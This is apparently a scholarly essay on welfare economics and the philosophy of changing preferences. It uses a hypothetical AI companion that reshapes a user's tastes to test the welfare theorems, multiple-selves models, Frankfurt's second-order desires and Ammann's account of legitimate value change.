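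The proof is short. Suppose people have finished trading, and someone proposes another way of sharing out the goods that Ann prefers and nobody dislikes. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her present one, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the present one, because anyone who could have had an equally good bundle for less would have spent the difference on something better. In total, then, the proposed bundles cost more than the present ones. But if people are only exchanging what they already have, both sets of bundles contain the same goods and must cost the same. So the proposal is impossible. (In an economy with production, the proof also uses the fact that firms maximise profit.)

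The proof relies on fixed preferences at the step where Ann prefers the proposal, because she has to rank it by the same preferences she used when shopping. If the new arrangement would change her tastes, the proof still shows that nobody can improve on the market outcome, judged by the tastes people have under that outcome. It doesn't show how they would compare the two arrangements after living with the new one.

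Suppose everyone in a town divides 30 free hours a month between friends (F hours) and an AI companion (C hours), and an hour of either costs the same. People who spend 20 hours with friends come to rank their months by F² × C, which is highest when F = 20 and C = 10. People who spend 20 hours with the companion come to rank them by F × C², which is highest when F = 10 and C = 20. The town can therefore settle at either division.

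Both equilibria, (20, 10) and (10, 20), are efficient by the preferences that prevail in them. In each, everyone ranks the current equilibrium above the other, by 4,000 to 2,000. The theorem applies to both but doesn't rank them. Albert and Hahnel quote Pollak's worry that, if tastes are malleable enough, the theorem may only reflect the fact that "people come to want what they get".

According to the Second Welfare Theorem, the converse of the First, any Pareto-efficient outcome can be a competitive equilibrium if the government begins by redistributing what people own in the right way. The main extra condition is convexity, which roughly means that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that production has no increasing returns. The theorem supports the view that governments can pursue fairness through transfers and leave the rest to markets.

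A government that relied on the Pareto criterion would need to know people's preferences both to identify an efficient outcome and to work out the prices at which people would choose it. If people's tastes changed between those two steps, its prices could suit tastes that nobody still had.

### A fixed standard for a whole life

In 1971 von Weizsäcker asked whether the efficiency theorems apply to an economy that influences people's tastes. Gintis concluded that the First Welfare Theorem fails in such an economy. He expected changing preferences to produce many equilibria and thought a planning board would have to choose the efficient one.

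Albert and Hahnel disagreed. In their model, a person's satisfaction in any period depends on what she does then and on her personality, skills, knowledge and values, which depend on what she did earlier. Each activity therefore satisfies her present preferences and develops her future ones. Piano lessons may give a child a little pleasure now and make her enjoy concerts for the rest of her life. A person's lifetime well-being, W, is the sum of her satisfaction in all periods, with later periods discounted if she is impatient.

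They also assume that, unlike the consumers in von Weizsäcker's and Pollak's models of habit, she knows exactly how each choice will change her, so she can shape her tastes on purpose. If she expects concerts to become expensive, she may take fewer music lessons so that she won't miss going to concerts.

On these assumptions, Albert and Hahnel show that both welfare theorems still hold. An equilibrium also exists if preferences over whole lives are convex, though they admit that changing preferences make this less plausible. Music lessons, for example, can have increasing returns, since a few may do little for a person while a long course may bring her decades of enjoyment. If there are several equilibria, all are efficient, so nobody needs Gintis's planning board to find an efficient one.

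The theorems still hold because Albert and Hahnel apply the Pareto criterion to W, a person's ranking of whole lives, including the tastes she would have in them. This ranking stays the same even if her tastes change every year, so it is an unconditional preference in Pollak's sense. Pollak had considered a lifetime standard like W. He accepted that it would suit people who foresee their habits but was reluctant to use it for people who don't.

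Such foresight would also resolve the case of the town. Each resident would compare life at (20, 10) with life at (10, 20), including the tastes each brings, and choose the one with the higher W. Unless the two tied, identical residents would all choose the same life. Their choices between whole lives would reveal how the two rankings compare. But real people mostly choose one month at a time without knowing what they will want later, and those choices are consistent with either life having the higher W.

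The proof also requires that no one affects anyone else except through the market. It covers a woman who shapes her own tastes, but not one whose tastes a company shapes without paying for the effect.

Albert and Hahnel argue that changing preferences make other faults in an economy worse, and they did not intend their result as a defence of markets. Suppose a concert costs 10 per listener to put on, and people buy 20 − p thousand tickets at a price of p. They would buy 10 thousand tickets at a price of 10, but a monopolist charges 15, so they buy only 5 thousand. Because they expect the high price to last, they also take fewer music lessons, which reduces the number of tickets they want at any price by 3 thousand. They then buy only 2 thousand.

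An economist who takes these new tastes as given will calculate that people would buy 7 thousand tickets at the proper price and report a shortfall of 5 thousand. The true shortfall is 8 thousand, because at the proper price people would have kept up their lessons and bought 10 thousand. Albert and Hahnel argue that such gaps grow over time, and that neither the people affected nor economists who treat tastes as fixed can see their full size. A close match between what people want and what they can get may therefore result from the fault rather than show that the economy serves them well. They conclude that both theorems fail for actual market economies once economists properly account for work, effects on third parties and changing preferences.

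### Two theorems for economies with advanced AI

In two 2026 preprints, Elija Perrier restates the welfare theorems for economies where AI systems act for people and influence them. *Post-AGI Economies* covers the First Welfare Theorem, and its successor covers the Second.

In the paper on the First Welfare Theorem, a person's welfare is W(x, r, s), where x is what she consumes, r is her autonomy rights, and s is the "institutional state", which includes the rules on manipulation, delegation to AI systems, verification and liability. The modeller must also specify whose welfare counts. This always includes humans, but it includes an AI system only if the modeller chooses to add it, however clever the system is.

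Perrier calls an outcome "autonomy-Pareto efficient" if no feasible change in goods and tradable rights would raise one listed party's W without lowering another's. The comparison covers only outcomes with the same list and the same institutional state. The theorem is that a competitive equilibrium is efficient in this sense if seven conditions hold. The proof is essentially the one about Ann, except that she buys rights as well as goods.

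Several of these conditions concern AI. An AI system that buys things for someone must choose what is best for her or, if its aims differ from hers, the cost of that difference must enter her budget in a way that corrects its choices. Buyers must be able to rely on claims about quality and origin. The most relevant condition here is that nobody may manipulate another person's beliefs, autonomy or formation of preferences unless prices compensate for the manipulation or institutions govern it.

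In one of Perrier's examples, a firm sells an AI service cheaply while also running a technology that shapes its customers' attention and preferences. Supply of the service may equal demand, but the manipulation condition fails, so we can't infer from the theorem that the outcome is efficient. We can't infer that it is inefficient either, because the seven conditions are sufficient for efficiency, but Perrier doesn't claim they are necessary.

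Perrier suggests charging the firm for its effect on the customer's welfare, a remedy economists already use for pollution. But if the effect is a change in her preferences, someone has to put a number on it. Suppose Mara is at T, and the system changes her tastes but not what she consumes. Her score rises from 22 to 29, so the firm seems to have done her 7 units of good and to deserve a subsidy. If we halve her later scale, which changes none of her choices, T scores 14.5, and the firm seems to owe her 7.5.

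Perrier's W could settle this if it were a fixed function that measured welfare on one scale under every institutional state and every set of tastes. It would then serve the same purpose as Albert and Hahnel's lifetime standard, and would raise the same question of how anyone could discover it. One reason Perrier gives for including autonomy in W is that satisfying an induced preference is worth less than satisfying one a person formed herself, but Perrier doesn't explain how to measure the difference.

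The paper on the Second Welfare Theorem examines the timing of manipulation. A government announces prices, transfers and rights, calculating the prices from people's preferences at that time. It then carries out the transfers, and people trade. Perrier proves that the plan fails if someone changes a person's preferences before she trades, so that she now prefers something else she can afford.

Suppose the government wants a resident of the town to end up at (20, 10). She ranks her months by F² × C, so the government gives her enough money for 30 hours and sets the same price for an hour of either good. If a company then changes her ranking to F × C², she buys (10, 20) instead. The same prices and transfers no longer lead her to the outcome the government chose.

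Perrier again lists seven conditions, but these are necessary for the standard method of proof to certify the plan, though other methods might still succeed. One condition requires someone to supply a "welfare selector" for AI systems whose welfare counts but whose choices in different contexts fit no single preference ranking. The selector is a rule for choosing which of the system's rankings to use in each context. Perrier requires the rule to be stable enough for the plan to work but doesn't say which ranking it should select. An economist comparing S and T for Mara lacks the same kind of rule.

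The paper also treats some changes of preference as benign for the plan. These include a person's own learning, public information and any change that leaves her liking the outcome chosen for her at least as much as anything else she can afford. So if a company made the resident adore (20, 10), the change would count as benign, even if the company did it by turning her against everything else. This is reasonable for testing whether the market will reach the chosen outcome, but it would be a poor test of whether the company had wronged or harmed her.

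Both preprints help to show which assumption has failed when market success stops being evidence of welfare, but they exclude comparisons across a change of preferences and so leave that problem unsolved. Suppose the town council asks whether banning companions that shape their users' tastes would make residents better off. The ban would change the rules on manipulation, so the council would be comparing two institutional states, but the amended criterion only compares outcomes within the same state. Perrier acknowledges that an efficient outcome in one state may be worse than an outcome in another. Each of the council's options could therefore pass the test on its own terms, as both of the town's equilibria did.

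### Judging by something other than preferences

In an August 2026 preprint, Ruan proposes judging an economy by people's capacity to flourish instead of by how well it satisfies their preferences. Ruan cites both of Perrier's papers and presents the theory as complementary to them, since economists have to know what is valuable before they ask whether markets can deliver it. The paper is conceptual and deliberately contains no equations.

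Ruan calls the proposal Flourishing Value Theory. It values something, such as an AI system, by the difference it makes to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Flourishing has physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary dimensions. It also requires agency, which includes being able to refuse, to leave and to change one's own aims. Gains in one dimension can't make up for a fall below a basic minimum in another, so a very entertaining AI companion couldn't make up for someone's lost health or independence.

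This gives an economist a standard that stays the same when Mara's tastes change, so he can at least ask whether T is better for her than S. He might find that T leaves her with weaker friendships but less anxiety, and that the companion has made it harder for her to imagine living without it. If one of these effects puts her below a minimum, he has an answer. Otherwise he has to decide how much friendship matters compared with peace of mind, which is close to what the earlier and later Mara disagree about.

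Ruan wants the people affected to help experts choose the dimensions, weights and minimum levels, through open procedures that let them challenge the result. But a companion that can change how much Mara values her friends can also change what she tells the council about the importance of friendship. The council might adopt weights that favour S if it consults residents before they use the companion, but weights that favour T if it consults them after most have used it for years.

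## Can one person be treated as several selves?

Economists and philosophers have methods for predicting what a group will do when its members want different things, and for judging what would be best for the group. Some have applied these methods to one person whose preferences change. They treat the person at different times, or with different preferences, as separate people called selves, so the earlier Mara and the later Mara form a group of two.

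Most economists who treat one person as several selves want to predict what she will do. The philosophers who took up the idea mainly wanted to judge what she ought to do or how well her life goes, which requires much stronger assumptions.

### Plans that people don't carry out

A person who plans her spending years ahead can usually revise the plan later. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when she would stick to it. He assumed that the weight she gives a pleasure depends on how far away it is. Suppose she multiplies a pleasure now by 1, a pleasure a year away by 0.6 and a pleasure two years away by 0.54. In 1956 she can plan for a pleasure worth 10 in 1957 or one worth 12 in 1958. She values them at 6 and 6.48, so she plans to wait. In 1957 she values them at 10 and 7.2, so she takes the smaller one.

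Strotz proved that she will keep to her plans only if the weights shrink at a constant rate, as in 1, 0.9, 0.81. With those weights, in 1956 she prefers to wait (9.72 to 9), and in 1957 she still does (10.8 to 10).

With any other weights, she may keep resolving to start saving next month. If she notices the pattern, she can bind herself in advance, which Strotz called precommitment. He did this himself by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although it meant forgoing interest. Or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

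Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for example by procrastinating. But the same reasoning works for a change of tastes like Mara's. Suppose she is at S (12 evenings with friends, 4 sessions) because her free plan allows only 4 sessions a month. If she upgrades to an unlimited plan, she will acquire the later tastes and then choose between P and a month of heavy use, H. The company also sells a fixed plan that customers can't change after signing up.

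| Month | Evenings, sessions | Earlier tastes (2F + C) | Later tastes (F + 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, free plan | 12, 4 | 28 | 20 |
| P, unlimited plan | 10, 10 | 30 | 30 |
| H, unlimited plan | 4, 14 | 22 | 32 |
| Fixed plan | 10, 9 | 29 | 28 |

If Mara doesn't foresee the change, she upgrades to get P but ends up at H, which scores 22 by the tastes she had when she upgraded. Economists call such a planner naive. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would choose H, so she stays at S, or takes the fixed plan if the company offers it.

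Robert Pollak showed in *Consistent Planning* (1968) that Strotz was wrong to think a sophisticated planner would behave as if she discounted the future at a constant rate. He also found that when utility is logarithmic, naive and sophisticated planners save the same amounts, so an observer can't tell from their savings whether they foresaw the change in their preferences. According to Tyson's *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (2007), economists later came to assume sophistication routinely, with little argument that it fits the people they study.

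Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, explain that Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) treated the person at each decision date as a separate player in a game. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only her own move. We can find one in Mara's game by working backwards. The later Mara would choose H over P, so the earlier Mara can only end up with S or H, and she chooses S.

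Longer games may have several equilibria. Game theorists often keep only the "subgame-perfect" ones, in which every player's move would be her best from that point on, even at points the game never reaches. Asheim (1997) argues in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* that consistent planning requires an even stricter condition.

### Why the equilibrium is not a welfare standard

Without the fixed plan, Mara's game ends at S, even though she prefers P to S by both her earlier and her later tastes. The two selves don't reach P because the later Mara can't promise the earlier one that she will stop at 10 sessions. An equilibrium describes what selves will do when they can't bind one another, and the result can be bad for all of them.

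It doesn't reveal a ranking of outcomes either. Peter Hammond made this point in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), using the example of someone who would like to try a drug and then stop, would rather never start than become an addict, and will not want to stop once he has started. Mara is in the same position. If the company withdrew H, she would upgrade and live at P. While H is on offer, she stays at S. So whether she ends up at P or S depends on whether H is available, even though she doesn't choose H in either case. No single ranking of the three months would produce those choices.

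The naive planner's choices are even harder to interpret. Tyson quotes Blackorby and colleagues as saying that, in retrospect, her behaviour "makes no sense from any point of view".

Strotz himself doubted that anyone could derive a welfare judgment from his model. Economists often appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own choices should settle what is good for them, but Strotz thought it had no meaning here because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Each brother might set up a trust that his successors can't break, or spend heavily on his favourites while he still can. An economist who wants to respect the family's choice has to decide which brother's choice counts as the family's.

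As a practical compromise, Strotz would let people commit themselves to plans that begin a couple of years ahead. Mr Smith in 1955 can judge fairly impartially between Mr Smith in 1960 and Mr Smith in 1970, since both are a long way off. This is a sensible remedy for impatience, but it doesn't help Mara. She has one set of tastes or the other at every date, so waiting doesn't make her impartial between friends and sessions.

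Gul and Pesendorfer question whether we need several selves. A woman might lock her savings away because she would otherwise spend them next year. If she is two selves, this helps this year's self and hurts next year's, so its effect on her welfare is ambiguous. But she may be one person who, in both years, prefers not to have the money within reach because she finds temptation too hard to resist. In that case, the same behaviour makes her better off in both years.

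What Mara says when she reaches H might help to tell the two cases apart. If she wishes she had taken the fixed plan, she sounds like one person who gave in to temptation, but if she is glad that nobody stopped her, she sounds more like someone with new tastes.

A person's selves can also disagree even when she carries out all her plans. Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, considers people whose choices are consistent but who care less about past consumption than present consumption. Someone who splits 100 evenly between two years may stick to the plan and still wish in the second year that she had spent less in the first, because last year's dinners now matter less to her. So an economist who sees her follow the plan can't assume that her selves agree on it.

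### Old desires and other possible lives

Philosophers had begun to ask what selves owe one another. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a man who in his youth wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still care about poetry later, but who has since lost all interest. It seems odd to tell him that he should write poems for his younger self's sake. But if that desire gives him no reason to act because he doesn't have it now, the desires he will have at seventy seem to give him no reason either, and most people think he should save for his old age. Anyone who counts future desires but ignores past ones has to explain the difference.

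Some past desires can be set aside without any such argument, because the person wanted something only on the condition that he would still want it later. Brandt's six-year-old probably wanted his roller coaster ride on the assumption that he would still like roller coasters at fifty. Bykvist (2007) points out in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that ideals don't carry this condition. Someone whose ideal is to be honest wants to be honest even in a future in which he has stopped caring about honesty. Mara has a strong reason to mind losing interest in her friends if loyalty is one of her ideals, but little reason if she values them only while she enjoys their company.

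Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and to lose his ideals with age. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise that she won't revoke it if he changes his mind, and to regard the older man as somebody else. When the older man asks her to revoke it, she has to decide which man she made the promise to, and whether the older man can release her from it. Treating them as two selves describes her difficulty well but doesn't tell her what to do.

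Bykvist's answer to changing preferences starts with a person considering marriage who will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), he judges each life by how she would feel about it while leading it and ignores how she would feel about it from some other life. He credits Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) with what seems to be a similar principle. The 2007 paper uses grids of numbers that are positive if she likes a life, negative if she dislikes it, and zero if she is neutral.

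| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, so the agreement criterion favours life 1. But she would be neutral about life 1 while leading it, and would like life 2 while leading that. Bykvist compares these two attitudes, the 0 and the 6 on the diagonal, and concludes that life 2 is better for her. She would spend life 2 wishing for life 1, but he argues that if this regret makes her life worse, the 6 already reflects it, because it is her attitude to the whole life, including the regret.

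For Mara, the diagonal contains 28 for S by her earlier tastes and 29 for T (5 evenings, 12 sessions) by her later ones, but these scores aren't comparable as they stand. Bykvist needs to know which months she would be neutral about and how strongly she likes or dislikes the others. Suppose the earlier Mara is neutral about a month that scores 24 and the later Mara about one that scores 33. She would then like S by 4 and dislike T by 4 while living them. S is better for her whatever the scale, because halving or doubling a dislike doesn't turn it into a liking. But if the neutral score is 20 for both, she would like S by 8 and T by 9, and halving the later scale again reverses the result.

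Bykvist also argues against adding up the views of all a person's selves. If a person would love life 2 while leading it, he sees no reason to mark it down because she would have hated it if she had led life 1. This is persuasive when the objecting self never exists. But he assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, and Mara's change. If she ends up at T, the earlier Mara really lived, made plans and objected to T. Bykvist says his theory doesn't yet cover conflicts over time or the creation of new desires.

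### A weighted average of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew addresses conflicts over time by having a person decide as if for a group made up of her past, present and future selves. In a project description for the University of Bristol, he compares this to combining climate scientists' judgments into one estimate of future sea level. The person values each outcome by the weighted average of the utilities her selves assign to it, then chooses using her present estimate of the probabilities.

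Suppose both Maras judge both months. The later Mara prefers T by 9, and the earlier one prefers S by 6. If the later Mara's judgment has weight w and the earlier one's has weight 1 − w, T has the higher weighted average when 9w > 6(1 − w), or w > 0.4. (The symbol w is a weight between selves, not the value of a session.) But this threshold depends on the scale of the later Mara's utility function.

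| Later scale | Later preference for T | T wins if the later weight exceeds | Averages at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 4.5 | 0.57 | S 19, T 18.25 |
| Unchanged | 9 | 0.40 | S 24, T 25.5 |
| Doubled | 18 | 0.25 | S 34, T 40 |

Halving the scale of the later Mara's utility has the same effect on the comparison as halving her weight relative to the earlier Mara's. Giving both selves equal weight therefore doesn't tell us how S compares with T unless we also specify how much one unit of the later Mara's utility is worth in units of the earlier one's.

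A common way to set the scales is to give each self's worst option 0 and her best option 1. With only S and T available, each Mara gives her favourite month 1 and the other 0, so S and T tie at equal weights. If P is also available, both Maras give it 1. The earlier Mara then gives S 0.75 and T 0, while the later Mara gives T 0.9 and S 0, so T beats S. Adding P changes how S and T compare, although neither Mara's feelings about them have changed.

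It might be better to look for something that matters to Mara as much as it did before. Suppose that at both dates she would give up two sessions to avoid a day of toothache. Two sessions are worth 2 by her earlier tastes and 4 by her later ones. If toothache is as bad for her now as it was then, 4 later units equal 2 earlier ones, so we should halve the later scale, and S wins at equal weights. But toothache may be worse for her now that fewer friends come round to cheer her up, and her willingness to give up sessions can't rule that out. The method depends on the assumption that toothache is as bad for her as before, though it is easier to believe that toothache matters to her as much as it did than that friendship does.

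Pettigrew bases the weights on what members of a group owe one another. In LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that members take in turn. The head may favour her own projects a little but has to consider everyone else's. Future selves have a claim because they will live with the decision. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew suggests that past selves may also have a claim if their sacrifices put the present self where she is. If the earlier Mara worked overtime for years to save the money that now pays for the companion, the later Mara might owe the earlier one some loyalty to her friends.

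These reasons suggest that no self should have all the weight, but they don't determine an exact weight, such as 0.4. The idea of a duty to oneself is also peculiar because, as Marcus Singer objected in 1959, a person who owed herself a duty could release herself from it. Pettigrew can answer that the earlier Mara isn't there to release anyone, but this answer treats the selves almost as strangers, which makes it harder to explain why the later one should give up what she wants for someone who no longer exists.

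The weights also depend on how we count selves. If Mara changed at thirty, after ten years as an adult and with fifty to come, weighting her selves by years gives the later one five-sixths of the weight. A company could increase that share by changing her tastes at eighteen instead. If we give each distinct set of tastes the same weight, a person who changes gradually will have as many selves as we choose to distinguish, and those from the years of change may together get more weight than the rest.

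Other critics doubt that people know enough to take an average. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't appreciate until they have had them, so nobody can say beforehand how much their future self will value the result. Pettigrew replies that a person can be uncertain about her future utilities, as she is about the weather, and can use evidence from other people to assign probabilities. Paul thinks that choosing parenthood from such statistics would be inauthentic. Sarah Moss objects instead that a person may not know enough to be entitled to those probabilities.

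Pettigrew's reply seems fairly strong for an AI companion used by thousands of people, because the company may have good statistics on what users come to want. But Mara can use those statistics only if the company shares them. They also show only how her choices are likely to change, not the scale of her later utility.

### Ranking lives with the tastes included

Harsanyi tried to find that scale with extended preferences, which rank pairs of an outcome and a set of tastes. They resemble Pollak's unconditional preferences, but Harsanyi also used gambles to measure their strength.

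Harsanyi asked people to imagine an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond, 2013) revisits Prasanta Pattanaik's 1968 objection to this approach. A person's choices between gambles, with her tastes held fixed, do not determine the scale of her utilities, so the total depends on scales we choose. We could make one person a dictator by shrinking everyone else's utilities. For example, if we divide the later Mara's utilities by 100, T wins only if her weight exceeds 98.5 per cent.

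Hammond's solution is to let people also choose between gambles that vary the chances of becoming each person. Suppose a judge has to pick S or T before learning whether she will live there with Mara's earlier or later tastes. If the judge is indifferent when the chance of the later tastes is 40 per cent, then 0.6 × 6 = 0.4 × 9, and the scales are comparable as they stand. If she becomes indifferent only at about 57 per cent, we should halve the later scale. The judge's choices therefore determine how the two scales compare, which Mara's own choices could not do.

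However, different judges may give different answers. The earlier Mara might be indifferent at 70 per cent, because she can't see much value in a life centred on a chatbot, while the later Mara might be indifferent at 20 per cent. With equal weights, S then comes out better on the earlier Mara's exchange rate and T on the later Mara's, so we still have to choose which date's exchange rate to use.

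Serge-Christophe Kolm hoped to avoid this by including everything that shapes a person's preferences, such as upbringing, temperament and tastes, in the description of each life being ranked. He thought everyone would then rank the lives in the same way. John Broome objected that a cause of preference is not an object of preference. The judge's own upbringing still influences her ranking, even if the description of each life includes an upbringing. Hammond thinks the same traits might serve as both cause and object in a suitable mathematical model, but he says that constructing one properly remains an unsolved problem. He adds that he has not shown that everyone would share the same ranking even with such a model.

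It can also be hard to imagine the pairs. Adapting an example of Amartya Sen's, Hammond asks how a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fanatic could compare being dragged to each other's games. The cricket enthusiast has to imagine sitting through cricket as someone who finds it baffling. Mara has an advantage because she has lived with both of the sets of tastes she is comparing. But she remembers her evenings with friends as the person she is now, so her experience helps less than it first appears to.

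### Selves that exist only because of the choice

So far the later Mara has had a say in whether S or T is better. But she may exist only because the AI system changed Mara's tastes. If Mara had stayed at S, she would have kept her earlier tastes, and the later Mara would not have existed.

Counting created selves gives the company an odd incentive to create desires that are easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined someone offering to make you addicted to a harmless drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for it and always have a free supply. Hardly anyone would think this an improvement, but if welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, you should accept, since every day would bring a strong desire and its satisfaction.

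Parfit suggested counting only global desires, those about how one's life as a whole should go. Bykvist does the same, and he also distinguishes liking something from merely wanting to avoid its absence, so a person who acquires a strong wish not to have headaches gains nothing from each day without one. These restrictions exclude the drug, because the addict needn't like his injections or approve of a life spent taking them. They don't exclude the companion if Mara enjoys her sessions and has come to think a life with them is good.

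A system could also make a self's preferences more intense. If both evenings and sessions came to matter ten times as much to the later Mara, her utility would be 10F + 20C, and T would win once her weight exceeded 6.25 per cent. Her choices wouldn't change, so the company could falsely claim to have intensified her preferences, and nobody could refute the claim from her behaviour.

Giving created selves no weight is a natural response, but it seems cruel. The later Mara would be living at T with tastes that count for nothing, so if someone cut off her sessions and she was miserable for years, her loss wouldn't count. The response is also unstable. If we count only the selves who exist when someone decides, the later Mara has no weight the day before the system changes her and may have most of the weight the day after.

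Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether creating a happy person makes the world better. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new happy people. If this view is applied to selves, the later Mara's interests would count in every decision after she exists, but her satisfaction would not count as a reason for having created her. This removes the company's incentive to create contented selves.

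But a new self replaces the old one, rather than joining her as a new child joins a family. Someone will live through Mara's next forty years in any case, and the system affects which tastes that person has. This is more like choosing which of two children to have than whether to have one. Most people think parents have some reason to choose the child who would have the better life, even though neither child exists yet. If the same is true of selves, we have to ask whether the later Mara would be better off at T than the earlier one would have been at S, which again requires a common scale.

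The table shows how much depends on who may judge which month. When several tastes count, they have equal weight.

| Whose tastes count | S | T | T with the later scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those she has before the choice | 28 | 22 | 22 |
| Those of whoever would live in the month afterwards | 28 | 29 | 58 |
| All those she has had by the end of that life | 28 | 25.5 | 40 |
| Both sets, for both months | 24 (34 if doubled) | 25.5 | 40 |

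Pettigrew's remarks about parenthood fit the third row best, since he values becoming a parent by what a person's past, present and future selves would think of it, including the self she would become. On that reading, the later Mara's judgment of S doesn't count, because she doesn't exist in S. T then scores 22 + 7w and beats S only if her weight, w, exceeds six-sevenths (about 0.86), up from 0.4 when both selves judged both months.

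In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew applies his theory to nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. A common test is whether a nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Pettigrew proposes using the weighted average instead, which still counts the earlier self's values, so later approval alone doesn't establish that the person is better off.

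Averaging still gives a good influence and a bad one the same verdict when their scores are the same. Suppose the boy whose school turned him into a reader first valued video games over books by 6 and now values books over games by 9. His numbers are the same as Mara's, so with the same weights and scales, the school and the company get the same verdict. If one deserves a better verdict, the reason must be something other than how strongly the earlier and later selves prefer their own outcomes.

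## Does it matter how the change came about and whether the person wanted it?

Most people would judge the school that made the boy a reader more kindly than Mara's companion, even if the numbers were the same in both cases. Perhaps this is because the boy wanted to become a reader, while Mara never wanted to care less about her friends. Or perhaps the school changed him by fairer means than the company used on her.

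### Wanting to want less

People have preferences about their own preferences. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that these second-order preferences (he called them desires) set persons apart from other animals, which want things but don't care which of their wants they act on. He compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. The "wanton" takes the drug without caring which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it.

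Mara may resemble the unwilling addict. With her later tastes, F + 2C, she chooses T (5 evenings with friends, 12 sessions) over S (12 evenings, 4 sessions), but she may wish she wanted fewer sessions, as she used to. An economist can't learn this from her choice between S and T, because she would choose T whether or not she was happy with her tastes. The economist would have to ask her, or notice that she has paid for an app that blocks the companion after ten o'clock.

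If Mara does wish she had her earlier tastes back, that is useful evidence. The usual objection to judging her welfare by those tastes is that she no longer has them, but the wish is one she has now. The economist can therefore use her earlier tastes on the basis of what she currently wants.

George (2001) argued in *Preference Pollution* that markets don't respond to second-order preferences, people's desires about their desires, and that economists can show this with their own definition of efficiency. For example, suppose the company earns 20 a month from Mara's stronger taste for sessions, and she would pay 30 a month to be rid of it. If she paid the company 25 a month to leave her tastes alone, both would gain. But she can't buy this in any market, so the company goes on changing her tastes, much as a factory goes on polluting a river when it doesn't have to pay the people downstream.

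It also matters who has to pay. A company that could charge its users 25 a month to leave their tastes alone would have good reason to threaten to change them. If Mara had a right to her own tastes, the company would need her permission to change them, and it would offer at most 20 for something she values at 30. Her tastes would stay the same either way, but she would be 25 a month poorer if she had to pay the company.

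Second-order preferences aren't always the better guide to a person's welfare. A gay man who has learned from people in his town to be ashamed may badly want not to want men, and it would be wrong to give that wish more weight than his desire for men when judging his welfare. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so calling them second-order doesn't explain why they should take priority over the others.

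### When she is glad to want it

The hard case for this approach is an influence that changes both levels. Suppose the companion makes Mara prefer it to her friends and also makes her glad that she does. She is now like the willing addict. According to a Pomona College page on Frankfurt, his will isn't free, since he would crave the drug whatever he wanted to want. Frankfurt still held him responsible for taking it, because it was "his will because he wanted it to be". But that doesn't show the change is good for Mara, since a person can be fully responsible for a habit that ruins him.

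The company can produce this result without planning to. Users who wish they used the companion less will cancel more often than users who are happy with how much they want to use it. If the company keeps whichever messages retain subscribers, it will tend to keep those that make people glad that they want more sessions.

The companion may also have changed whether Mara wants to be glad, so we would need a fourth-order preference to check that third-order one, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered this regress by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to the person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance when those motives move them. Both answers end the regress, but they don't help with Mara, because a skilled influence could leave her committed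 to the companion and free of any restlessness.

An economist could judge the change by the second-order preferences she had before she met the companion, since it can't have shaped those. This test would support some changes that her earlier tastes would not, because someone who dislikes opera may want to learn to like it. But it would not support the change in the boy, who had no wish to become a reader, or in the drinker who never asked for treatment and didn't want to want a sober life.

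*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's kind of answer, which depends on how a person's desires fit together, with a "procedural" one, which depends on how the person arrived at her higher-order preferences. It associates the procedural answer with Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* warns against being too strict about where a person's values come from. Everyone's values come partly from society, so a person can be autonomous without being the ultimate source of her values, as long as she can assess them critically. Manipulation can damage that ability, which is a reason to look at what the companion did as well as at what Mara now wants.

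### Three ways to come to love jazz

*The Value Change Problem* (Ammann, 2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Preventing change can wrong people because they sometimes change their values on purpose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of practising an art to appreciate it better. A companion that kept Mara's tastes fixed would stop her from changing them in this way.

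Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government came to power, not whether its policies are good. In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. A recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

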